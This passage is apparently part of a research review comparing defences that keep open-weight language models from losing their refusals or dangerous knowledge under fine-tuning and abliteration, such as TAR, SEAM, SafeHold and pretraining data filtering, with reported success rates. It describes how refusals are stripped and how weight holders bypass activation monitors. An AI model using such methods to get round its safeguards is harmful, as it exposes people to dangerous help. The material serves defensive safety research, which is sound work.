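TAR did much better on these questions, but accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 points on average. It was also far less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of requests in a standard test, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Refusals are probably harder to protect because a chat model is already trained to be helpful, so an attacker only has to extend that behavior to harmful requests. TAR also lowered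 the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

Later tests were less favourable. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but its general knowledge score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that gap. When they applied TAR to three models themselves, it lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 in one and had no effect in the other two. A review they cite found a similar pattern across such defences. Papers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but the best result confirmed by outside testers is several hundred.

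SEAM, another defence, tries to make harmful training ruin the model. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. A small training step of size η towards harmful answers changes the weights by −η*g*ₕ, which changes the ordinary loss by about

−η (*g*ₕ · *g*ᵦ)

SEAM adjusts the weights until the gradient for complying with harmful requests and the gradient for ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the model to comply then also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

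This reasoning applies only to changes that follow the gradient, and abliteration doesn't follow it. On three sets of harmful requests, Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration raised the share that a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully to between 73% and 96%, compared with 85% to 97% for the undefended model. The TAR version gave harmful answers to 26% of one set and 62% of another. For the third set, the paper reports 33% in one table and 77% in another.

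All these figures overstate what a single edited copy would do, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 copies answered it. A single copy, chosen using other requests, answered 8% to 84% of requests for SEAM and 6% to 40% for TAR. TAR therefore gives some protection against an edit it wasn't designed for. Kuo and colleagues also added abliteration to the defensive training, which lowered the success rates by a further 10% to 20%. They conclude that safeguards remain vulnerable if they leave the harmful knowledge in place.

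Much more is possible when a company runs the fine-tuning on its own servers. Tian and colleagues designed SafeHold for services where customers submit training data but the provider controls the training. It adds two terms to the customer's loss:

*L* = *L*customer + λ₁*L*first + λ₂*L*refusal

The provider computes both *L*first and *L*refusal on eight fixed harmful requests. *L*first is the KL divergence between the current and aligned models' predictions for the first token of the answer. *L*refusal is low when the model gives high probability to every token of a complete refusal, which addresses the failure where a model begins to refuse and then helps anyway.

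Tian and colleagues trained five models on purely harmful data. Across three tests of harmful programming, the models complied with an average of 95.08% of requests without the defence and 23.05% with it. The defended models fully refused only 2.73% of safe requests. That is a large effect for eight examples, but someone training a downloaded model can leave out the two extra terms.

### Knowledge the model never had

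Filtering the pretraining data addresses step 1 of the argument directly. O'Brien and colleagues searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. They either removed all of these documents or, in the later part of training, let a small classifier decide which to keep. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

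The unfiltered model scored 43.2% on the questions that are hard to guess, and the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on a harder version of the test, where the model doesn't see the options together. They showed no clear loss of general abilities.

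The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after training did. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly made it ineffective, which again suggests that the model still had the knowledge. A filtered model has much less hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to supply it.

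O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with dangerous information in the prompt. They also say that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Even their unfiltered model contained far less knowledge than Llama-3.1-8B, so it is uncertain how well filtering would work in a stronger model that can infer more from the remaining data. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusal, so their benchmark can't resolve this uncertainty.

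Filtering works differently for behaviour. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures, gave them ordinary safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
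| Safe text plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags marking harmful text | about 8% |

Training only on safe text made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise what it should refuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. By this account, filtering can make a model less dangerous after it loses its refusals, but can't prevent that loss.

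Maini and colleagues' best result is promising, but it comes from a mild test. They fine-tuned on mathematics, which was among the least damaging datasets in Cao and colleagues' study of 138 fine-tuned models, and they were not trying to remove refusals. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered version of these models on harmful answers, it was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. Prompts containing several examples of harmful answers worked better on the filtered version.

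*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compares how original and abliterated versions of ten models respond to 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Six of the models come from Maini and colleagues' project. Of those six, the model trained with the full recipe lost the fewest refusals, and the one trained only on safe and rewritten text lost many. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal through the network, and that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach.

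The experiment gives only limited support to that conclusion. None of the six models had refusal dialogues as its only safety data, and adding such dialogues to the rewritten text made refusals more robust. With 50 harmful requests, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The edit may also have failed to remove the refusal direction. As the paper describes it, the procedure subtracts the harmful average from the harmful activations and the harmless average from the harmless ones before looking for a direction. This subtraction eliminates the difference between the averages, which is how Arditi and colleagues defined the refusal direction. This might be why Qwen3 lost no refusals. A model could appear robust because its refusals are spread widely or because the edit deleted something else.

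### Who benefits from what survives?

The harm signal that survives at the request's last token is most useful to someone who runs a model for others. After testing it on realistic requests, a hosting company could use it to monitor models that customers have fine-tuned, stop harmful requests before the model answers, and perhaps restore refusals. This would help when fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident, because the company and its customer both want them back.

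A person who removes refusals on purpose has no reason to run the monitor, which is separate software that reads the activations. Anyone who controls the weights can run the model without it. For that person, the valuable part of what survives is the model's knowledge and skill. Hossain and colleagues likewise point out that defences that act during or after fine-tuning require a provider in control, and that only those built in before release can protect downloaded weights.

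Control also gives providers more options for handling dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without such knowledge and let trusted researchers connect the model to a specialist database. With an open-weight model, the developer can't decide who makes that connection.

### Is partial resistance worth having?

A defence that fails against full-strength harmful training could still help with accidents and half-hearted tampering. When Hossain and colleagues used full-strength training, the harmfulness scores were at least 0.82 whatever the defence. They also tried a weakened form, limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. There, a tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama-3-8B.

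The main obstacle to tampering with filtered models may be getting the training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 training steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training data on a dangerous subject is harder to get. The relatively harmless biology, chemistry and cybersecurity materials used in this research cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

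The usual reply is that only one person has to strip the model and publish it, because everyone else can download the result. A defence that multiplies the work by 100 may stop most people, but it achieves little if one skilled person persists and shares the model. Such models already spread this way. 10a Labs counted more than twice as many compressed copies as original modified models. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also warns that nobody can recall all the copies.

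This reply is very strong against defences that protect only refusals, since thousands of models with their refusals removed are already public. It is weaker against filtering. Many people want a model that doesn't refuse, but far fewer have both the expertise to teach a model dangerous biology and a motive to publish the result. The two kinds of defence can support each other, because removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it what was filtered out of its training data. Delay also has some value if others use the time to prepare, although nobody knows how long a given defence would last.

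A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do after someone removes its refusals. Developers can test this before release, using the same limit on lost ability as Hossain and colleagues and tasks that measure competence as well as compliance. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for such tests, reported no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were running them comprehensively.
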